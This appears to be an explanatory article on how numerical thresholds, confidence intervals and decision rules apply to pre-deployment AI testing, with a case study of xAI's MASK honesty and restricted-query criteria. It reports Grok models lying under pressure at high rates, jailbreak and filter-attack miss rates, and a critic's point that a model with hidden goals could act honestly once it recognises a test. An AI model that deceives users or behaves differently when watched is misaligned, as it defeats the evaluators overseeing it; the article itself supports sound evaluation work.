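# Numerical thresholds in pre-deployment AI evaluation: point estimates, confidence intervals and decision rules

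## What a numerical threshold has to specify

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing that a developer, a government institute or an outside laboratory does on an AI model before its release. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Others measure how often its safeguards fail, for instance how often it gives out instructions that its developer has trained it to withhold. The result is usually a rate or a score, and a release plan or a regulation may set a threshold for it, which is the value at which the decision about the model changes. The developer may release the model if the result falls on one side of the threshold, and otherwise has to fix something, add safeguards or wait.

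A threshold is often a single line in a plan, such as "the model answers fewer than 5% of restricted queries", where restricted queries are requests the model must refuse under the developer's policy. Two teams could test the same model against that line and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, because the line leaves them to design most of the test.

### What the one-line rule leaves open

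"The model" might mean the neural network alone, or the network together with the developer's standing instructions and the filters on its inputs and outputs. The two can have very different answer rates. If the public will only use the filtered product, the filtered rate is the relevant one. If the developer intends to publish the network itself, anyone can run it without the filters, so the filtered rate is of little use.

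"Restricted queries" is vaguer still. The evaluator has to choose topics and languages, and decide whether the prompts are plain requests or attempts to trick the model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, cites work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5–20% after minor changes of syntax. A modest reading is that a score applies only to the phrasings tested. Levy and Perl go further and take the finding as proof that benchmarks can certify unsafe systems. If the threshold is 5% and most of the switches run in one direction, switching at those rates could move the result by as much as the threshold itself.

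A threshold also has to specify what counts as an answer. A model may refuse a request but still name the key ingredient, or it may comply with a confident recipe that would never work. In automated evaluations, software grades the responses, and that software is often a language model (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science [NAAIMES], 2026). Grading errors affect the score. Suppose a model answers 2% of queries, and the grader catches all of those but also marks one refusal in fifty as an answer. The score would then be almost 4%.

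Language models' responses to the same query also vary between attempts, so a plan needs to specify how many attempts each query gets and how to combine the results. A model that answers a query 1% of the time will answer it at least once in ten independent attempts about 9.6% of the time. The same behaviour can therefore fall well below or well above a 5% threshold, depending on the counting method.

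The 5% threshold also doesn't specify the number of prompts, and with only 20, a single answer puts the score at 5%. It doesn't specify how much doubt about the true rate the developer may tolerate, or what happens after the test. A pass could lead to release to everyone or only to a small group of testers, and a fail could lead to retraining and another test. If the team may keep retesting until the model passes, the threshold loses much of its meaning. Some results will be too close to 5% to be clear with the number of prompts used, and the plan needs an action for those too.

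Evaluators cannot rely on an agreed default to fill these gaps. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide that covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

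### The true rate and the estimate

In a hypothetical test, the threshold is 5%. The evaluator draws 400 prompts at random from a large pool of restricted queries, submits each one once to the release version of the model with its filters on, and grades the responses. The model answers 14 of the prompts, or 3.5%.

That 3.5% is a point estimate, the single value that the evaluator computes from the test results. The developer wants to know the true rate, which is the share of the whole pool that the model would answer under the same conditions. This rate is the target quantity (statisticians say "estimand"), and nobody observes it directly. It is defined for a stated model, population of tasks and test condition, so changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated.

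Evaluators do not always make clear which quantity they want to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, separates two quantities that a single reported score can conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the test set, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST's ranges of uncertainty were wider for generalized accuracy because that estimate also depends on which questions happened to be chosen. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is nearly always the one that matters for a release threshold, since users will ask questions that are not in the test set.

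A threshold can apply to something other than the overall failure rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets its threshold on the probability that the next input will reveal a failure that testing has not already found. That probability never rises as testing continues and goes to zero in the long run, whereas testing does not change the overall failure rate of an unchanged model. A plan that says only "below 5%" therefore leaves unclear which probability the developer means.

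### From 14 answers to a range of true rates

Reasoning back from the 14 answers to the true rate requires a model of how such a count arises. The usual choice is the binomial model. It treats each prompt as a toss of the same weighted coin: the AI system answers with probability $p$ and refuses with probability $1-p$, and the outcome on one prompt carries no information about the outcome on any other. The probability of exactly $k$ answers in $n$ prompts is then

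$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The factor $p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of one particular sequence containing $k$ answers, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such sequences. The number of answers has an average of $np$ and a standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. With a true rate of 5% and 400 prompts, the average is 20 answers and the standard deviation is about 4.4.

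Some queries are more likely than others to get an answer, but drawing them at random from a large pool gives every trial the same overall chance before the draw. The assumption that trials are independent fails more easily, because a test set may contain many near-copies of one prompt.

The invented result best fits a true rate $p$ of 3.5%, but it does not rule out 2% or 5%. The probability of exactly 14 answers is about 10.8% if $p$ is 3.5%, 3.8% if it is 5%, and 1.6% if it is 2%.

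A confidence interval gives a range instead of a single estimate. It comes from a method that captures the target quantity in a stated share of repeated tests, by convention often 95%. When only one end of the range matters, the evaluator uses a one-sided interval. An upper confidence bound supports the claim that a rate is below a threshold, and a lower bound supports the claim that it is above.

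A test with no failures is the easiest case to follow. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on the reliability of systems that learn by trial and error, includes an example with about 45 failure-free runs. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 45 clean runs in a row would be $0.95^{45}$, or just under 10%, and a higher failure rate would make it lower still. The upper bound on the failure rate at 90% confidence is therefore just under 5%. The true rate could still be above that bound, but 45 clean runs would then have had less than a 10% chance of occurring.

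The confidence level describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true rate. If evaluators drew a fresh set of 400 prompts a thousand times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the one interval an evaluator has. If a developer builds only models with a true answer rate of 6% and tests each at 95% confidence against the 5% threshold, fewer than one in twenty will pass by chance, and all of those passes will be wrong despite the 95% confidence level. Calculating the probability that a particular model is safe also requires an estimate of how likely it was to be safe before the test, which the 400 prompts do not provide.

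The 95% confidence level also accounts only for random sampling error, not for a biased grader or a pool of queries that real users would never send.

### Two kinds of error

A false pass clears a model whose true rate is on the unsafe side of the threshold, and a false fail holds back one whose true rate is on the safe side. In the invented example, releasing the model would be a false pass if it really answers 6% of the pool, and holding it back would be a false fail if it really answers 3%. Outsiders tend to bear much of the harm from a false pass, while a false fail tends to delay the developer, lose it money and keep a useful product from its customers.

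When the number and quality of trials are fixed, a developer can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. Requiring a lower score to pass reduces false passes but adds false fails. To reduce both, the developer needs more or better trials.

Which results are worrying depends on the type of threshold. The 5% line is a safety threshold, and the developer is trying to show that a failure rate is low. A capability threshold concerns an ability, such as breaking into a computer network unaided, and can serve two opposite purposes. A developer who wants to release the model without extra safeguards has to show that the ability is absent, so the upper bound of the confidence interval has to be below the threshold. An evaluator looking for early warning wants to detect that the ability is present, so the lower bound has to be above it. If the threshold is success on 20% of the tasks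 and the interval runs from 12% to 28%, the result shows neither absence nor presence. Unless the plan states in advance which of the two has to be shown, the developer can claim that the threshold was not crossed and the evaluator can claim that it was not ruled out.

Low scores in a capability test deserve particular suspicion, because a model that has the ability may still fail if the evaluator gives it poor tools, too little time or a clumsy prompt. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability, and NAAIMES includes elicitation experiments in its guidance on automated evaluation. Weak elicitation lowers scores, so a test meant to show that a model lacks a capability may pass a model that has it. The 5% rule can produce a similar false pass if the evaluator tries restricted queries only in their most naive form.

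### Decision rules in measurement standards

Laboratories that test physical goods have to make the same kind of decision, and the term "decision rule" comes from their standards. ISO/IEC 17025:2017, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, defines it as a rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when stating that something conforms to a requirement. NIST's *Decision Rule* lexicon entry reproduces this definition. JCGM 106, a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), defines it similarly, as a documented rule.

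JCGM 106 is especially useful for AI evaluation because it distinguishes two limits. A tolerance limit applies to the true value. In one of its examples, industrial waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. An acceptance limit applies to the measured value. The interval between the two is the guard band, and a laboratory can reduce false passes by setting a stricter acceptance limit, which widens the guard band. In the one-line AI rule, "fewer than 5%" could be a limit on the true answer rate or on the score, and a plan should specify which.

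The guide calls the risk of a false pass consumer's risk and the risk of a false fail producer's risk. It also distinguishes the probability that a laboratory will accept a non-conforming item from the probability that a particular accepted item is non-conforming. For the developer with the 6% models, the first probability was under one in twenty and the second was one. A "coverage interval" in JCGM 106 is easily confused with a confidence interval, but only the coverage interval can be read as containing the true value with a stated probability, given the information available.

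The OIML guide gives procedures for setting an acceptance limit that achieves a desired probability of conformity. Those procedures do not determine how much risk to accept, and the guide calls the choice of both limits a business or policy decision. It covers only a single measured property and a choice between accepting and rejecting, though it acknowledges that in practice one might measure again. AI evaluations often need that third option, so "decision rule" is used more broadly here to mean an advance statement of which results lead to which action, including how uncertainty is treated.

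### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act also calls for numerical thresholds for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in employment and law enforcement. Article 9(8) (European Commission, *Article 9*, version of 27 July 2026) requires providers to test such a system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its intended purpose. Because the thresholds must be "prior defined", a provider cannot choose them after seeing the score. The article gives no number or confidence level, and does not define a probabilistic threshold. Under paragraph 5, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

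Levy and Perl argue more broadly that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or provides a way to verify it. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before technical testing begins. This would at least let people see and dispute the value judgement.

Article 9(8) does not apply yet. The amending regulation, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the EU product legislation in Annex I. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, so Article 9(8) does not by itself govern the release of a large language model.

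### Four ways to turn the number into a rule

A provider who has fixed a metric and a threshold still has to choose how the result will count, and there are four main positions. The simplest is to compare the observed score with the threshold. In a scenario from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. A stricter position requires a confidence bound to clear the threshold, which is how *CORE-RL* certifies a failure rate of 5%. Bayesian and cost-based rules start from the odds that the model is unsafe and the relative seriousness of a false pass and a false fail. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), for example, a more serious false pass calls for stronger evidence before release. The fourth position treats the number as one input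 to a wider judgement, partly because statistical evidence is sensitive to the design of the metric, to biased data and to the assumption of independence, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* acknowledges.

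## The case for comparing the observed score with the threshold

The simplest decision rule is to compare the point estimate with the threshold. In the invented test, the model answered 14 of 400 restricted queries, or 3.5%, which is below the 5% threshold, so it passes. It would also pass with 140 answers in 4,000, or with 1 in 29, because the rule doesn't adjust for the number of trials.

Comparing the observed score with the threshold ignores uncertainty, which is naive for many tests. But the rule has some advantages, and in certain tests the uncertainty is small.

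### Reasons to use the plain comparison

Anyone with the published threshold and score can check whether the score crosses the threshold, without raw data, software or an opinion on which kind of interval is best. This is useful when a developer tests its own models, since outsiders may see only the headline figure.

Comparing the observed score with the threshold also avoids the statistical model needed to put an interval around the 14 answers. That interval would be too narrow if some of the prompts were near-copies of each other. The direct comparison can't get the uncertainty wrong because it doesn't estimate it, but the uncertainty remains.

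A cautious developer can set the release limit below the highest true rate it would accept. If a true rate above 5% would be unacceptable, the plan could set the limit at 3%, which leaves a guard band of two percentage points. With 400 prompts, a 3% limit allows 12 answers, and a model with a true rate of 5% would pass less than 4% of the time. The invented model, with its 14 answers, would fail. But the margin only works for the test size the developer planned for. With 40 prompts, the same limit allows one answer, and a model with a true rate of 5% would pass about 40% of the time.

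Sampling error matters much less if the threshold applies to a fixed set of questions. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $i$ on a single attempt. If the evaluator reruns the same $n$ prompts and the attempts are independent, the number of answers varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Prompts that the model always answers or always refuses add nothing to this sum. Suppose that, of the 400 prompts, the model always answers 12, answers 4 half the time, and always refuses the other 384. It will average 14 answers, with a standard deviation of 1. No rerun can produce more than 16 answers, so the model will always stay below the limit of 20. An interval for the whole pool of queries would be much wider. But if the plan's limit applies only to these 400 prompts, and the grader is consistent, comparing the score with the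 limit without an interval loses almost no information.

### How often the rule passes a model

When the prompts are a sample from a larger pool, chance has more influence. An operating characteristic curve plots the probability that a rule passes a model against the model's true rate. The table gives some points on the curve for the rule "fewer than 5%", using the binomial distribution.

| True answer rate | 40 prompts (at most 1 answer) | 400 prompts (at most 19) | 4,000 prompts (at most 199) |
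|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 66% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 52% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 47% | 49% |
| 6% | 30% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 7% | 22% | 4% | under 0.1% |

A model whose true rate is exactly at the threshold passes close to half the time, however many prompts the test uses. More prompts bring the score closer to the true rate, but it still falls above or below that rate about equally often. The model passes slightly less than half the time because a score of exactly 5% fails, and with 400 prompts it gets that score about 9% of the time.

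The table also shows that the two kinds of error are about equally likely under this rule. With 400 prompts, it fails a model with a true rate of 4% about 18% of the time and passes a model with a true rate of 6% about 17% of the time. This is sensible if releasing a model slightly over the threshold is about as bad as holding back one slightly under it. If the test is large enough, most models that wrongly pass will also be only slightly over the threshold. With 400 prompts, a model with a true rate of 7% passes only 4% of the time.

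Those odds are harder to defend when a false pass could do far more damage than a false fail. The rule also gives developers of bad models an incentive to run small tests. The 7% model has a 22% chance of passing with 40 prompts, more than five times its chance with 400, and the rule allows its developer to choose 40.

### xAI's two thresholds

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has published thresholds in this bare form along with many of its test results. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI gave the limit for an honesty test called MASK as "<X%", with 50% as an example. It gave example limits for tests of dangerous knowledge in the same way, such as 15% on a virology test where expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The draft's numbers were placeholders, and xAI intended to set the thresholds for malicious use in a later version.

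That version took about six months. Meanwhile, xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a major model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The finished *Risk Management Framework* and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are both dated 20 August.

In the framework, xAI (2025) set two criteria for deploying a system: "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which the draft had given only as an example. The framework dropped the draft's example limits on dangerous knowledge, although xAI still planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks. xAI gave no sample size, confidence level or interval for either criterion, and the natural reading is that the observed score only has to be below the threshold.

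MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The evaluator gives the model a reason to lie about a fact, then asks about that fact in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. In a made-up example, the model might play a publicist whose client wants to deny a product recall, and then be asked directly whether the recall happened.

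The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. The rest can include evasions, refusals and questions on which the model has no stable belief, as well as honest answers, so a model could score below 50% and still tell the truth quite rarely.

### Releases on both sides of the line

The honesty criterion had its first test within a week, when xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. This result would have failed the criterion under any statistical rule. If xAI used all 1,000 questions that it describes MASK as containing, a 95% interval would run from about 69% to 75%, far above the limit.

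xAI released the model anyway. It noted that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention its own limit. One possible cause, it suggested, was safety training that taught the model to answer every query without a clear intent to do something prohibited. It argued that the result raised no serious concern, because Grok Code Fast 1 was for coding and xAI did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk of misuse and loss of control to be low, partly because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. These may be reasonable arguments about risk, though xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general chat. But the criterion had no exception for coding models or weaker models.

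In the framework's last section, xAI did allow a more general exception, writing that for some releases the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. The February draft had a similar sentence, but just before it xAI had written that safeguards would be adequate "only if" benchmark performance was within the stated thresholds. The August version dropped that condition. xAI did not invoke the benefits clause in the Grok Code Fast 1 card, so it is unclear whether it regarded the release as an exception or the criterion as less than a requirement.

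The next card, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, had a different problem because it reported four dishonesty rates for one model, only two of which met the criterion. The rate was 47% when the model reasoned before responding and 63% when it did not. Adding a short instruction to be truthful lowered these rates to 21% and 54%. xAI stated in its results that the deployed instructions contained no explicit request to avoid deception, although elsewhere in the card it described such an instruction as a measure it had implemented. It advised developers who especially needed truthful answers to turn on reasoning and add the instruction themselves. Without the instruction, only the reasoning mode met the criterion, and the framework did not specify whether both modes had to pass.

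Grok 4.1 was much closer to the threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (17 November 2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 49% for the mode that reasons first and 46% for the mode that responds directly. Both pass under a plain comparison. Grok 4 had scored 43%, so the increase to 49% in the reasoning mode used up most of the remaining margin, and the rule doesn't account for that either.

If xAI scored all 1,000 questions and they are a random sample of similar questions, the 95% interval for the 49% result is

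$$0.49 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.49\times 0.51}{1000}},$$

or about 46% to 52%. The interval includes the threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about 27% of the time. For the 46% result, the interval is about 43% to 49%, entirely below the limit. The plain comparison gives both modes the same verdict even though the evidence for one is a good deal stronger.

A fair defense of the rule is that xAI set its limit "on MASK", which is a fixed collection of questions, and the model scored 49% on those questions. The interval of 46% to 52% reflects how the score might have differed if the benchmark's creators had written other questions. If the limit applies only to the existing questions, the only chance variation is between runs of the test, and that variation could be much smaller. But a developer interested in the risk of losing control of a model presumably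 cares about more than those 1,000 questions.

### Which answer rate has to be below 1 in 20

The criterion for restricted queries is harder to check, though it looks just as simple. In the August framework, xAI linked it to an internal set of biology and chemistry queries developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The Grok 4.1 card has no answer rate under that name, but several of its figures could be relevant.

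For requests that violated its safety policy, xAI reported answer rates of 0.07 with reasoning and 0.05 without. This test used several thousand prompts in six languages and covered much more than biology and chemistry. If the threshold applied to this test, the reasoning mode failed. With 3,000 prompts, for example, the interval around 0.07 would be about 0.06 to 0.08, which is entirely above the threshold. We can't tell whether the other mode passed, because a rate reported as 0.05 could be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.055, on either side of the threshold. Even a simple comparison of score and threshold requires the score to be reported to enough decimal places.

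When xAI added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the rates were 0.02 with reasoning and 0.00 without. They were lower because this test measured something different, whether a jailbreak made the model answer a request it would previously have refused. On AgentHarm, a test in which the model can take actions as well as talk, the rates were 0.14 with reasoning and 0.04 without.

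The figures closest to the framework's wording are for a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. It missed 3% of restricted biology prompts and none of the restricted chemistry prompts. When the prompts also contained an attack on the filter, it missed 20% of the biology prompts and 12% of the chemistry prompts. The model may still refuse a prompt that the filter misses. If the model answered 7% of the biology prompts that got through under attack, the whole system would answer only 1.4% of those submitted. If the attack worked on the model as well, the rate could be as high as 20%. xAI published no figure for the filter and model together, so a reader cannot tell whether the system's answer rate was above or below 1 in 20.

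xAI also disclosed an error in its earlier results. The refusal test was supposed to cover several languages, but for previous cards it had run only the English prompts. The cards for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast had reported answer rates of 0.00 on this test. Part of the rise to 0.07 may therefore come from the added languages and part from the model itself, and xAI warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with the old ones.

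### Objections to the thresholds themselves

The framework's best-known numbers drew harsh criticism soon after they appeared. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable AI system pursues goals its developers never intended. MASK mostly measures whether a model goes along with a prompt that pushes it towards a false conclusion. A model with hidden goals might behave honestly throughout the test, either because it recognised the test or because honest behaviour would get it released.

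He also thought that a 50% limit would be far too high even if MASK measured the right thing, especially since evasions don't count as lies. His example was Grok 2, which lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%. If a developer trained its models to score well on MASK, the score would also become less informative.

Stein-Perlman considered the 1-in-20 limit for restricted queries a step in the right direction but too weak. xAI had not specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. A low average over a fixed set of prompts also gives limited protection against a determined user, who needs to find only one working jailbreak and can then reuse it.

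When he reposted the article a week after publishing it, he wrote that xAI had not replied. In the framework, xAI had conceded part of the point about hidden goals, noting that a model may change its behaviour if it can tell it is being tested. xAI did not explain why 50% was an acceptable rate.

None of these objections is about sampling error. A confidence bound would not make MASK a better measure of misalignment, and it would not have changed the result for Grok Code Fast 1. Stein-Perlman criticised that release too, because the criterion applied regardless of a model's purpose. The episode supports one argument for comparing the observed score directly with the threshold, because an outsider could spot the breach by reading two public documents side by side.

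### How the numbers disappeared

xAI (2025) kept both criteria, in the same words, when it reissued the document as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 30 December. By then it had reported dishonesty rates of 71.9% and 63% for models it had released.

xAI next reported a dishonesty rate of 27% in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, using what it called a modified version of MASK. It did not describe the modification. It attributed the improvement over Grok 4, which the card lists at 43%, to better instruction-following. The Grok 4.1 card gives the same figure for Grok 4, so xAI may not have used the same version of the test for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. The 27% covers only the mode in which a single copy of the model works alone. xAI gave no score for the mode that combines several copies, because the MASK prompts interfere with each copy's instructions.

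Neither number appears in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) instead promised to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin and to base the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduced a version of the test called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The dishonesty rate was 0.67%, which xAI described as a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published on 12 August and revised on 17 August with a corrected MASK result, reported a rate of 1.90%.

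| Model | Card | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 (rate from the November card) | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
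| Grok 4.20, single copy | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

The grading changed along with the models, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 49% to under 1% came from the models. xAI could have shown this by publishing a score for Grok 4.1 under the new grading, but it did not. The new grading may well be better, since an actor reading lines is not lying in the ordinary sense. If so, much of what the old limit restricted may have been role-play.

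The later answer rates also look low. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93% of the requests it should have refused on the company's general refusal test, well under the old limit of 5%. xAI also stated that the model's dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry was below the safety thresholds in its framework. However, the June framework gives no numbers for those thresholds, so readers have no published limit to compare with Grok 4.6's score of 67.4% on the virology test.

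## The case for requiring a confidence bound to clear the threshold

Comparing the point estimate directly with the threshold makes sense if a false pass and a false fail do similar damage. If a false pass is much worse, the developer should have to show that the model is on the safe side of the threshold, and a small test that happens to go well should not be enough.

Drug regulation went through a similar change. Regulators once took the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the failures that followed, including thalidomide, led to the modern requirement for trials large enough to detect harm. If a drug harms one patient in five, a trial of ten patients will still show no harm about 11% of the time.

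If the plan only compares the point estimate with the threshold, a bad model can pass a small test by luck. If it instead requires the 95% upper confidence bound to be below 5%, a model would fail a 40-prompt test even if it refused every prompt, because a model with a true compliance rate of 5% would also refuse all 40 about 13% of the time.

### From a hypothesis test to an upper bound

Statisticians set the burden of proof by choosing a null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data count strongly against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, meaning its true answer rate $p$ is at or above the 5% threshold $p_0$. The test is one-sided because only a low number of answers counts against this hypothesis.

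Suppose the model answers $k$ of $n$ prompts. The evaluator first works out how likely a count that low, or lower, would be at a given true rate:

$$F(k;n,p)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

This probability falls as $p$ rises, since a model that answers more often is less likely to produce a low count. Of all the unsafe rates, 5% therefore gives a low count its best chance. If $F(k;n,0.05)$ is no more than 5%, every higher rate makes the result even less likely, and the evaluator can reject the whole null hypothesis. (It is a coincidence that both numbers are 5%. One is the threshold, and the other is the largest chance of a false pass that the test allows.)

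To find the upper confidence bound, the evaluator runs the same test on every possible rate, starting from the top. The test rejects very high rates easily. As the candidate rate comes down, the observed count becomes less surprising, and the rejections stop at the rate $u$ for which

$$F(k;n,u)=0.05.$$

This $u$ is the 95% upper bound. The test rejects every rate above $u$ and no rate below it, so it rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level exactly when $u$ is below the threshold. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, use this equivalence to calculate, before any testing, how often a system with a given true error rate will earn a certificate.

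The bound is called the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution directly, without an approximation, and software usually computes it as

$$u=\text{Beta}^{-1}(0.95;\;k+1,\;n-k),$$

where the right-hand side is the point below which a beta distribution with those two parameters has 95% of its probability. Beta distributions also appear in Bayesian statistics, but as *RubricWorld* (2026) points out, here the formula is only a way to compute the bound and involves no prior belief. When the model answers nothing, the equation shrinks to $(1-u)^n=0.05$. The solution is roughly $3/n$, an approximation that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses for software that has run without a failure.

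### The acceptance number and the guard band

In the hypothetical test, the model answered 14 of 400 prompts. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would answer 14 or fewer about 9.9% of the time, which is too often to reject the null hypothesis. The upper confidence bound is about 5.4%, so the model fails under this rule, although it passed when the developer compared its 3.5% score with the threshold.

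To find the acceptance number, which is the largest number of failures that still counts as a pass, the evaluator can lower the count until the probability drops to 5% or less. The probability is 6.1% for 13 answers and just under 3.6% for 12, so the acceptance number is 12. A plan can state this rule in advance as "400 prompts, pass with at most 12 answers". This keeps much of the simplicity of the plain comparison, because an outsider can check the result by counting.

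Twelve answers out of 400 is a score of 3%, so the rule has a guard band of two percentage points below the 5% threshold. A fixed 3% release limit would work the same way with 400 prompts, but the confidence bound adjusts the limit when the number of prompts changes.

| Prompts | Acceptance number | Highest passing score | Guard band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | no score passes | – |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 5 points |
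| 100 | 1 | 1% | 4 points |
| 400 | 12 | 3% | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% | 1.2 points |
| 4,000 | 177 | 4.4% | 0.6 points |

A developer who wants to pass with a score close to 5% has to use more prompts. A small test makes it harder for any model to pass, so a developer with a bad model no longer gains from using a small test.

The rule is slightly stricter than its nominal 5% level because answers are counted in whole numbers. The evaluator cannot set the chance of a false pass at the threshold to exactly 5% and has to settle for just under 3.6%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the same property for the lower bound on an AI system's success rate. Whatever the number of trials, the bound is wrong no more often than the stated error rate, and the whole-number counts make it somewhat cautious.

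### Cleared, exceeded or undecided

With an upper bound of 5.4%, the developer has not shown that the model is safe, though it may still be, since 3.5% remains the best single estimate. A rule with only "pass" and "fail" gives this model the same label as one that answered 60 prompts.

To keep them apart, the plan can use both ends of the interval and allow three outcomes. The model is cleared if the upper bound is below the threshold, and has exceeded the threshold if the lower bound is above it. Any other result is undecided. With 400 prompts, a 5% threshold and a 95% one-sided bound in each direction, 12 answers or fewer clear the model and 28 or more show that it exceeds the threshold. Counts from 13 to 27 are undecided, including the 14 in the example.

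A plan also has to specify what happens in that middle range. The developer might hold the model back, release it only to a small group or collect more data. Extending a test until the model passes raises the chance of a false pass, unless the plan accounts for the extra testing. If the burden of proof is on the developer, an undecided result cannot lead to an unrestricted release.

Some recent work outside release testing also distinguishes evidence against a claim from too little evidence to judge it. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that tests hypotheses about medical images. When it finds no significant effect, it labels the hypothesis refuted only if the study was large enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect of interest. Otherwise it labels the hypothesis "underpowered", as it did for a comparison with 13 patients and a 38% chance of detecting that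 effect. Under the audit rules in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an auditor may call a claim that a compressed model performs as well as the original "underpowered for its own assertion", but never false.

Some decisions need an upper bound for one claim and a lower bound for another. *RubricWorld* accepts a change to an automated grader's instructions only if the lower bound on the share of targeted errors it repairs is high enough and the upper bounds on the new errors it causes are all low enough.

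*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the upper bound to the rate at which a filter misses attacks. It calculates this rate from malicious examples only, so adding harmless prompts cannot lower it. It also certifies the filter on examples that were not used to write the candidate instructions. If a developer tuned a model on the test prompts, the failure count would be misleadingly low, and so would the bound.

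### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, show how much uncertainty a small test leaves. One AISI test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

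AISI did not set a pass mark for this test, but suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that completes the attack at least 50% of the time. Judged by point estimates, the first checkpoint falls below that threshold, at 30%, and the second above it, at 60%. But the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the first and from about 26% to 88% for the second. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result is conclusive. With ten attempts, a model would need 0 or 1 successes to be shown to be below the threshold, and 9 or 10 to be shown to be above it.

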